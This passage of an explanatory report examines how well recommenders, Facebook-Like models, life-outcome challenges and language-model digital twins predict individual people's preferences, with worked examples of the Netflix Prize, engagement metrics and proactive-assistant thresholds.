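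Asking forecasters what would follow from a particular result is a better way to expose their disagreement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. People can disagree about this even if they agree about when AI will reach that level, and vice versa.

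Lifland and colleagues' forecast is the first in the table that events could test, but it may not be easy to judge. Their milestone depends on a choice between using only AI and using only people, which no company will face. A company at that point would probably keep both, so outsiders would have to work out from its records which one it could do without.

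## Predicting tastes and traits from clicks, ratings and likes

Forecasts that computers will predict what people want are easier to check than forecasts of the singularity, and some of the bolder corporate ones are already old enough to judge.

### Early forecasts from Google and Amazon

In August 2010 Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, told the *Wall Street Journal* that more and more searches would happen without anyone typing. He thought most people wanted Google to tell them "what they should be doing next" more than they wanted answers. He believed this was possible because Google already had a rough idea of its users' identities, interests and friends (*Eric Schmidt on Future of Search*, 2010). The Next Web's *Google's Eric Schmidt* (2010) lists the end of the search box among his predictions. In January 2011 he was still talking about Google knowing what you want before you search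 (Weintraub, *DLD Video*, 2011).

Google tried this in 2012 with Google Now, which showed people travel times, flight delays and sports scores they hadn't asked for. Its later Discover feed offers articles based on a person's past activity. But people still use the search box billions of times a day. Much of what Google Now got right didn't depend on working out what people wanted. A phone can use a flight booking in your email to warn you about a delay, whether or not you want to go. Schmidt gave no date or measure of success, so it is fairest to say he was right about the direction but wrong about the search box.

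Amazon applied for a patent on "anticipatory shipping" in August 2012 and received it in December 2013, according to Harvard's *Can Amazon read our minds?* The system would predict purchases from past orders, wish lists, shopping carts and how long a cursor hovers over an item, according to Reuters Events' *Amazon Looks To Ship Stuff Before You Order It*. Packages could wait at shipping hubs or on trucks until someone bought them. Companies patent many things they never do, though PBS NewsHour's *Amazon plans to ship packages before you buy them* (2014) treated the patent as a plan. Amazon has never announced a service that sends unordered parcels to people's doors. Instead, it forecasts how much each region will buy and moves the stock to warehouses nearby.

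A town's total demand for a product is much easier to predict than which households will buy it. Suppose 1,000 households each have a 2% chance of buying a certain toothbrush this week. If Amazon posted one to a household at random, it would be wrong 49 times out of 50. But it could expect about 20 sales in the town, and if the households decide independently, the total will nearly always fall between 11 and 29. Amazon can use that estimate to stock a warehouse, even though it can't tell which households will buy the toothbrush.

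### How a recommender works

A recommender, the software that suggests films or products, has to predict each person's tastes. Many recommenders start from a large table with a row for every person, a column for every film, and a rating in the few cells where that person has rated that film. They then predict the missing ratings.

The classic method, matrix factorisation, gives each person and each film a short list of numbers called hidden factors. To predict a rating, the computer multiplies the person's first number by the film's first number, does the same with the second, and so on, then adds up the results. It adds this total to an average rating. (Real systems also adjust for generous raters and popular films.)

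In an invented example with two factors, the average rating is 3.6 stars. Ben's numbers are 0.8 and −0.5, and Maya's are −0.3 and 0.9. A heist film has 1.0 and −0.6, and a quiet family drama has −0.9 and 0.8.

| | Heist film | Family drama |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3.6 + (0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.5 × −0.6) = 4.7 | 3.6 + (0.8 × −0.9) + (−0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 |
| Maya | 3.6 + (−0.3 × 1.0) + (0.9 × −0.6) = 2.8 | 3.6 + (−0.3 × −0.9) + (0.9 × 0.8) = 4.6 |

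Nobody tells the computer what the factors mean, though you might guess that the first is excitement and the second is seriousness. The computer starts with random numbers, predicts ratings it already has, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the errors. Suppose Ben gives the heist film 4 stars, so the prediction of 4.7 was 0.7 too high. If the computer corrects a tenth of the error at each step, it changes Ben's first number by 0.1 × −0.7 × 1.0, from 0.80 to 0.73, and his second by 0.1 × −0.7 × −0.6, from −0.50 to about −0.46. Its prediction for him drops to 4.6. It adjusts the film's numbers in the same way and repeats this across millions of ratings until the errors stop shrinking.

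Predicting tastes from ratings works because people's tastes overlap. A person won't have rated most films, but others with similar tastes will have, and their ratings can be used to predict that person's. The method can't predict the tastes of somebody who has just signed up, and it can't tell why a person likes heist films.

### The Netflix Prize and the floor under the error

The most famous test of these methods began in October 2006, when Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could beat its own recommender, Cinematch, by 10%. Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. Those ratings covered only about 1.2% of the possible pairings of customer and film.

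Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE). To calculate it, you square the difference between each predicted and actual rating, average the squares and take the square root. Errors of 0, 1 and 2 stars have squares of 0, 1 and 4, which average 1.67, so the RMSE is 1.29. Because of the squaring, one big error can count for more than several small ones.

Using each film's average rating as the prediction for every user gives a root-mean-square error of about 1.05. Netflix's Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the final test, and the winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, scored 0.8567 in 2009, a 10.06% improvement over Cinematch. A rival team got the same score but submitted it about twenty minutes later. The leading team had reached 8.43% in the first year, and the remaining 1.6 percentage points took nearly two more years.

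Netflix never used the full winning system, which blended hundreds of models. Its engineers wrote in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running it. By then Netflix was also mostly a streaming service, and it could learn things from what people had watched and abandoned that it couldn't learn from star ratings.

Part of the remaining error comes from the people doing the rating, who rate the same film differently on different days, just as Anna in the opening section repeated only 80 of her 100 answers. Suppose (the figure is invented) that when people rate a film twice, the two ratings differ by a root-mean-square 0.7 stars. Both ratings contribute to that difference, so each differs from the person's settled opinion by 0.7 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.5 stars. Even a computer that predicted everyone's settled opinion perfectly would then have an RMSE of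 about 0.5.

A score of 0.8567 is closer to the best possible score than to zero, though how close depends on how inconsistently Netflix's customers rated films. It is also a fairly large error on a five-point scale. If the computer predicts 4 stars, the customer might well give the film 3.

### Traits from Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used much the same mathematics to predict people's traits. Their table had 58,466 American volunteers as rows and 55,814 Facebook Likes as columns. A Like was a click showing approval of a page, band, brand or slogan, and at the time anyone could see them by default. Each cell held a 1 if the person had clicked Like and a 0 if not. They reduced the table to 100 factors per person, then looked for the combination of factors that best predicted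 each trait, always testing it on people whose data they hadn't used to find it.

For traits with two categories, they measured accuracy by picking a random person from each category and checking how often the model could tell which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trait | Pairs the model told apart |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
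| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% |
| Parents together until the person was 21, or separated | 60% |

Few of the clues were obvious. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak hints from popular pages, such as Britney Spears's.

For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues measured accuracy with the correlation *r*, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they match it perfectly. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. When people took the same openness test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes predicted openness scores almost as well as another sitting of the test did.

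Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a computer's predictions with the judgements of people's friends. Their 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-question personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, too few for the computer to be more accurate than a spouse.

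People overstate this result when they remember it as proof that computers know us better than our friends do. Judgements were scored against each volunteer's own answers, so a friend who saw through someone's flattering self-image would have lost points for it. The friends also had only 10 questions with which to describe the person. Youyou and colleagues have a reply to the first objection, which is that the computer's judgements predicted such things as drug use and physical health better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own ratings of themselves.

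Later work suggests that 0.56 was near the top of the range. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a review of many such studies that found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

### Right on average and wrong about one person

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means the computer would correctly pick the more extraverted of two randomly chosen volunteers about 69% of the time. A friend with a correlation of 0.49 would be right about 66% of the time. This difference is easy to detect in a study of thousands of people but nearly impossible to notice when judging one person.

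The 88% figure for gay and straight men is even easier to misread. It comes from test pairs with one gay man and one straight man, so it isn't the share of all men the model labels correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the study were gay, which is 43 in every 1,000. If the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, a cut-off low enough to catch 34 of those 43 would also flag about 197 of the 957 straight men. Only 15% of the flagged men would be gay, and a program that called everybody straight would be right 95.7% of the time.

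The model could still be useful to an advertiser, because a man on that list is more than three times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. But the list is a very poor basis for concluding anything about a particular man, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that such guesses could endanger people even when they were wrong.

### Why life events are harder to predict than tastes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a sobering test of how well data can predict people's lives. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, they had 12,942 pieces of information from the child's first nine years, including interviews with parents and teachers, test scores and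 observations of the home.

In 2017 they invited other researchers to predict six things about these families when the child was 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), and whether the household had experienced eviction, hardship, a layoff or job training. The 160 teams that entered saw the answers for half the families and had to predict the rest. Many used sophisticated machine learning.

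Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for everyone, so a perfect score is 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple formula with four inputs (the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome) did nearly as well as the best team and better than many. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. All the teams did well on typical children and missed the same unusual ones.

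People usually cite this as a failure and the Facebook studies as a triumph, but some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.43 for income. That is an R² of about 0.18, though the correlation sounds more impressive. The best teams did slightly better than that on grades six years ahead. The table compares several of the results using the same measure.

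| What researchers predicted | Squared error removed | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Age, from Likes | 56% | 34% |
| Film ratings, by the Netflix Prize winner | 34% | 19% |
| Personality, from online traces | 8–31% | 4–17% |
| School grades, six years ahead | about 20% | 11% |
| Income, from Facebook | 18% | 10% |
| Eviction, layoff, job training and grit | about 5% | 3% |
| Satisfaction with life, from Likes | 3% | 1% |

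(The Netflix figure is relative to guessing each film's average, which is a harder baseline to beat than one average for everything.)

Tastes still come out ahead of life events, but by less than you'd expect. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families, many of whom had children with grades far above or below the best team's prediction. They split squared error into two parts:

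prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much people differ even when everything the researchers recorded about them is the same. A better algorithm can't reduce it. Learning error, which more examples can reduce, is how far the algorithm's guess is from the true average for people with the same record.

The interviews turned up many irreducible prediction errors, including two caused by events that no survey at age nine could have recorded. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, according to the data, but her father died after the last childhood survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75 because, for that one term, he did his online schooling in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a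 stop to it.

Predicting a film rating has much less of this problem, because little happens between the prediction and the viewing. Lundberg and colleagues also expect prediction to be easier when someone's past behaviour of the same kind is a good guide. A customer has already made hundreds of similar choices, while families seldom have a long record of evictions to predict from.

The recommender also has an advantage in learning error. Netflix had 480,000 customers, and a modest number of factors captured most of what could be learned about their tastes. The teams in Salganik's challenge had only about 2,100 children with known grades, and nobody knows how to reduce 12,942 facts about a childhood to the few numbers that matter. Adding more facts could increase the learning error, because the algorithm would have to learn about more combinations of facts from the same children.

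Recommenders also look good partly because they don't have to predict everything. A streaming service can skip the thousands of films it is unsure about and show a customer ten safe ones. If she dislikes nine of them, she has still found something to watch. A social worker trying to predict which families will lose their homes has to assess the difficult cases too.

The evidence that computers will be able to predict what people want is strongest for small, frequent choices that people make soon after the prediction. It offers little support for the idea that a machine could predict what someone will want from life six years later.

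### When engagement goes up and benefit goes down

The newest recommenders work rather like language models, treating a person's history as a sequence and predicting what comes next. In 2025 engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported that a system of this kind called OneRec had raised the time people spent in its two main apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. Those are real gains for apps with hundreds of millions of users. But the engineers measured time spent, and companies rarely publish how often their systems are right about one person. (Language models that answer questions as a particular person are a separate line of work.)

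Time spent on a platform may not measure what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

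- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self would still benefit from another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session starts with a useful stretch that lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. This gives

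session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The useful stretch then lasts 10 items and brings a net benefit of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
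| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer with each row down to the fifth, where the user gets nothing out of them. Beyond that, the reflective self sees that a visit would do more harm than good, and the user quits. An engineer tracking only session length would see steady success and then a sudden collapse with no apparent cause.

If the platform leaves *p* at 0 and finds better content, so that the useful stretch lasts 14 items, sessions are exactly as long as in the fourth row, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. The engineer can't tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

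Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so this result can occur without a profit motive. Real platforms also have a financial incentive to keep people looking at the screen, because they earn most of their money from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out.

Under this model, engagement can still be a useful guide to benefit. If moreish items also tend to be more valuable, session length and benefit rise together up to a point, then diverge. That point depends on the actual content and can't be derived from a formula.

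### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, repost, linger and so on. The researchers showed users both sets in random order and asked, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

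Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets first. But the people in this study rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher, a tiny difference, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left people feeling worse about the other side.

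Across all tweets, the algorithm did very slightly better than no prediction at all, so the clicks did provide some evidence. It went wrong on political tweets, where one would expect people to react to things they don't want.

A defender of the algorithm could argue that people don't answer surveys truthfully. Someone may tick "no" on an angry tweet because that seems like the right answer, but enjoy the next one just as much. Milli and colleagues can't rule this out. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which isn't much like scrolling.

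When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of the hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

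A later experiment compared three feeds while people were using them: one ranked by engagement, one with the newest posts first, and one the researchers designed to give less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive conversation (Northwestern University, 2026). Over two months, the researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Their own feed exposed people to less toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much as before. This suggests that toxic posts had added little to people's enjoyment, however many clicks they drew.

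## Language models that answer as a particular person

A digital twin is a language model that answers in a particular person's place. It can respond to questions that nobody has asked before, whereas a film recommender can only predict how people will react to the films on its list.

### How researchers make a digital twin

Most twins are ordinary language models with very long instructions. Researchers put what they know about a person, such as an interview transcript, survey answers or past messages, into the model's context, which is the text it reads before answering. They then tell the model to answer as that person and ask it something new. They can use the same model for a thousand people by changing the text for each one.

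The alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on people's answers so that its internal settings change. This takes more work, and researchers usually train one model on many people instead of one for each person.

The best-known twins come from Stanford University. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, race, region, education and politics. Each spent two hours talking to an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which began by asking for the person's life story, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The average participant said about 6,500 words.

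The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did the same tasks.

For comparison, Park and colleagues made simpler twins. They gave some only a person's age, gender, race and politics, and others only a paragraph the person had written about themselves.

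The interview twins matched 69% of people's survey answers, and people matched 81% of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%, compared with about 70% for the simpler twins. In the money games, where players decided things like how much to share with a stranger, the interview made no significant difference to the size of the errors.

In late 2026 the team revised the study. They reran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. They also looked at whether a twin gets an answer right by finding it in the transcript or by inferring it. If a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, for example, the twin can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and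 some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, the twin has little information to use except what similar people tend to say.

(Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind. They designed the study and collected the data before that.)

### What a score of 85% means

The twin got 69% of the answers right. The 85% figure is that share divided by 81%, which adjusts fairly for people's inconsistency but not for how easy the questions are to guess.

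The table uses the results from the 2026 revision, in which people repeated 79.5% of their answers. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to each question and the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
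| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knows nothing about any individual gets a normalised accuracy of 75%. The interview twin gets 87%, which is only about half of the further 25 points that require knowing the person.

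Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose Anna answers a yes-or-no question afresh each time and says yes on 80% of occasions. She will give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118% (0.80 ÷ 0.68). So a twin can predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do, and one that scores 100% may still have room to improve.

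Even a perfect score would show only that a twin matched the person's recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, Park and colleagues didn't test whether a twin could pass for the person in conversation, fool a spouse, or remain a good likeness for years.

### The Columbia mega-study

Park's interviews are private, so researchers at Columbia University collected data that anyone could use. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and views, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. The researchers kept back the answers to 88 questions to test the twins, and asked people those questions again two weeks later.

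The twins scored 72% and the people 82%, for a normalised accuracy of 88%. But random guessing scored 59%, or 72% normalised. Guessing does this well because near misses earn partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a guess one point out earns 83%.

Those tests mostly used famous experiments that might have been in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. Each person's twin had that person's answers to the original 500 questions.

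| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Language models given a person's answers to nearly two and a half hours of questions were about as accurate as models given only 14 facts about the person, such as age, income and religion. The difference between the two accuracy scores, 0.748 and 0.746, is small enough to be chance.

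The correlation improves but is still low. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that a twin would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographic facts alone and 50% by chance.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations for their twins, but they calculated them across each person's answers instead of across people. A model can raise that kind of correlation by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees or disagrees with. This doesn't raise the correlation under Peng and colleagues' method, so their method better tests whether a model can distinguish one person from another.

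The mega-study is also harder because the new questions were often far from anything in the twins' data. That is still a reasonable test, because a twin isn't much use if it works only on questions like those its owner has already answered.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

The accuracy and correlation figures can change independently. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both people, while twins given more data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

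Predicting individuals more accurately can make a group forecast less accurate. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want a new swimming pool, and a model has this figure but no information about any particular resident. If every resident's digital twin gives the more likely answer, 60% of the twins will be right, but a poll of the twins will show 100% support. If the model instead assigns answers at random in a 60–40 split, the poll will show the correct 60%, but only about 52% of the twins will match the residents they represent.

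Listen Labs, which launched a commercial version of these twins in October 2026, announced that they matched the distribution of real people's answers with 93% accuracy. The swimming-pool model would score 100% on that measure, even though it uses no information about any individual.

Twins can also get group totals wrong. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of thousands of Americans on the centre's regular survey panel. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' totals differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. Approval of President Trump was 46% among the twins and 34% among the real people. Only 3% of the twins' answers reported hearing a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of the real people's.

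The twins' answers were also far too alike. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of twins thought China gains more than the United States from their trade, but only 42% of people did. That 42% was the largest group, so this is what you'd expect if nearly every twin gave the most likely answer. Changing the model changes which questions the twins get wrong. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that 70% of Claude's twins were dissatisfied with the state of the country, close to the true figure of 69% for Americans, while every twin running on GPT-5.1 was dissatisfied.

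Language models reproduce polls more accurately when similar polls have been run many times. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their twins came within about two points of real polls on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer subjects. (They work with Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people.) A model may have read hundreds of articles about presidential approval, so a close match there doesn't show that its twins simulate people well.

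Researchers who only need group totals may do better without digital twins. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that simulates groups without interviewing anyone, and compares it with Claude Opus 5.5. On new questions, Claude was off by about 3%, which means 3% of respondents would have to change their answers for the predicted split to match the real one. Claude also got the direction of differences between groups right 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the specialised system. These forecasts are useful, but they don't predict what any particular person thinks.

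In the mega-study, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that most tests of twins measure how well they predict answers, not how many real interviews a researcher can skip.

### Too typical and too rational

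Digital twins of unusual people tend to be less unusual than the people themselves. In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models predicted personality scores from people's writing. Most people score near the average, so a model that guesses near the average for everyone makes small errors overall but large ones for the people with the most distinctive scores.

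When twins do differ from one another, they often follow stereotypes. Peng and colleagues found that twins with 500 answers were about twice as close to twins with only demographic facts as they were to the people they represented. Park and colleagues measured the correlation between people's attitudes and their politics, which was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for twins with demographic facts and 0.38 for twins with interviews and surveys. So if a conservative disagrees with other conservatives about guns, their twin is likely to agree with the other conservatives.

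CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (2026) describes a study at St Petersburg University in which five models read interviews with 645 people and predicted their answers to psychological tests. The models made people seem too nice, overestimating their kindness and honesty and underestimating their narcissism and materialism. They did best on traits that people reveal openly in conversation, such as religious belief and extraversion, and worse on hidden anxiety and ideas about fairness.

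The most persistent error is that twins reason better than the people they imitate. They might give good advice as a result, but they predict those people's choices poorly. Toubia and colleagues asked people and their twins how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins.

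More personal data reduces most of these errors. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues measured eight distortions and found that adding interviews and survey answers to the demographic facts closed about half of the gap between twins and people on seven of them. The extra data didn't reduce the eighth, excessive rationality. The richer twins also agreed with their owners more often (73%) than with a model that knew nothing about the owner (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. However, the Stanford twins had an easier task, since they used survey answers to predict other survey answers.

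Interview twins predicted people's choices in the games no better than someone who guessed the average for every player. That is a serious weakness for predicting what people want, because participants had money at stake in those games.

### Assistants that act before anyone asks

An assistant that anticipates requests has to do more than answer questions correctly. *Proactive Computing* (2026) distinguishes between predicting what someone will need and deciding whether to act on it.

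How confident an assistant needs to be before it acts depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a useful reminder saves you five minutes and a useless one wastes one minute. The assistant should remind you whenever the chance that you need the reminder is more than one in six. Now suppose it can buy you a £200 train ticket without asking. This would save you £5 worth of time if you wanted the ticket and waste £200 if you didn't, so the assistant should be nearly 98% sure that you want the ticket before buying it.

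An assistant also has far more moments to stay silent than to speak. If a day has 1,000 waking minutes and five of them are good times for a reminder, an assistant that wrongly speaks up in 1% of the other minutes will interrupt needlessly about ten times. Even if it catches all five good moments, two-thirds of its interruptions will be unwelcome.

Current systems are a long way from reliably predicting what a particular person will do. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of people's computer use, including screenshots and clicks, to predict what each person would do next. A language model acting as judge rated 17.1% of the predicted sequences as a good match for what the person did. That is impressive given that a person could do thousands of things next. This accuracy is just about good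 enough for setting a reminder, but far too low for buying a train ticket.

*MemoProAgent* (2026), from Meta and several American universities, tests assistants that use a wearer's camera and a year of the wearer's memories. For example, if you pick up peanut biscuits for a dinner party and one of the guests mentioned an allergy nine months ago, a good assistant would warn you before you reach the till. Most of the memories are irrelevant, and the assistant has to get both the message and the timing right. No existing system scored above 15%, including leading models that could search the memories or read summaries of them.

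Scores fall quickly when an assistant has to get two things right at once. If it chose the right message 40% of the time and the right moment 40% of the time, and the two were independent, it would get both right 16% of the time.

Giving an assistant a better memory of the past can make it worse. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower on one test with several standard memory tools than with no memory. Those tools help a model find what a person said, but they don't track whether the person still means to do it. A system that kept a list of unfinished intentions and checked whether the time had come for each one scored highest with all three models tested.

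### How much of the gap could close

The optimistic case starts with the Stanford results, where the share of matched answers rose from 60% to 75% as the models went from using demographic facts to using an interview, then survey answers as well, and then fine-tuning. That is about four points short of people's own consistency. Choosing the data well also helps. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data and a small OpenAI model, and replaced each person's full set of answers with the ones relevant to the question. Exact matches rose from 57% to 62% in one round of questions and from 56% to 63% in another. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, which might correct the errors in the money games.

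The evidence that better models will close the gap by themselves is weak. Interview twins matched 68.9% of survey answers with GPT-4o in 2024 and 69.4% with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, on slightly different sets of questions. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Models improved enormously over this period at mathematics and programming, where a more capable model can work out the answer, but even a very capable model can't recover a fact about Anna that isn't in her data.

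Longer interviews don't look very promising either. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the twins still matched 67.1% of answers, so the other 96 minutes of talk added 2.3 percentage points. If every fivefold increase in interview length kept adding 2.3 points, a twin would need more than 2,000 hours of interviews to match people's own consistency. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

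Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports a similar result from a test developed at MIT and elsewhere. Researchers interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing, then asked how their views would change in new situations. The best model correctly predicted people's current beliefs 78% of the time and their answers in new situations 69% of the time. People repeated 86% of their own answers. Longer interviews made one model's predictions about new situations slightly worse.

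Much of the remaining error may be noise, since people don't always give the same answers. The Stanford figures allow a rough estimate. If people answer afresh each time and repeat themselves 79.5% of the time, the best possible model would match between 79.5% and 89% of their answers, depending on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in a few questions or spread across all of them. Between 11 and 20 answers in every 100 would then be unpredictable. The interview twin misses about 31, so noise would explain between a third and two-thirds of its misses. A better twin could in principle get the rest right.

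That calculation may still be too optimistic, because some wants don't exist until somebody asks about them. Suppose a researcher asks Anna whether her street should have taller buildings, which she has never thought about. She makes up an answer on the spot, and it might depend on the previous question or on how noisy her neighbours were that morning. No earlier interview could have contained it. Two weeks later she remembers her answer and repeats it, so the researcher records a consistent preference that the twin failed to predict.

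In the MIT test, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's view on healthcare would change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether the view would change. Either the interviews didn't reveal how much it would take to change someone's mind, or the people didn't know themselves. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by rewording the question the second time they ask it, so that people couldn't repeat a remembered answer.

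## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

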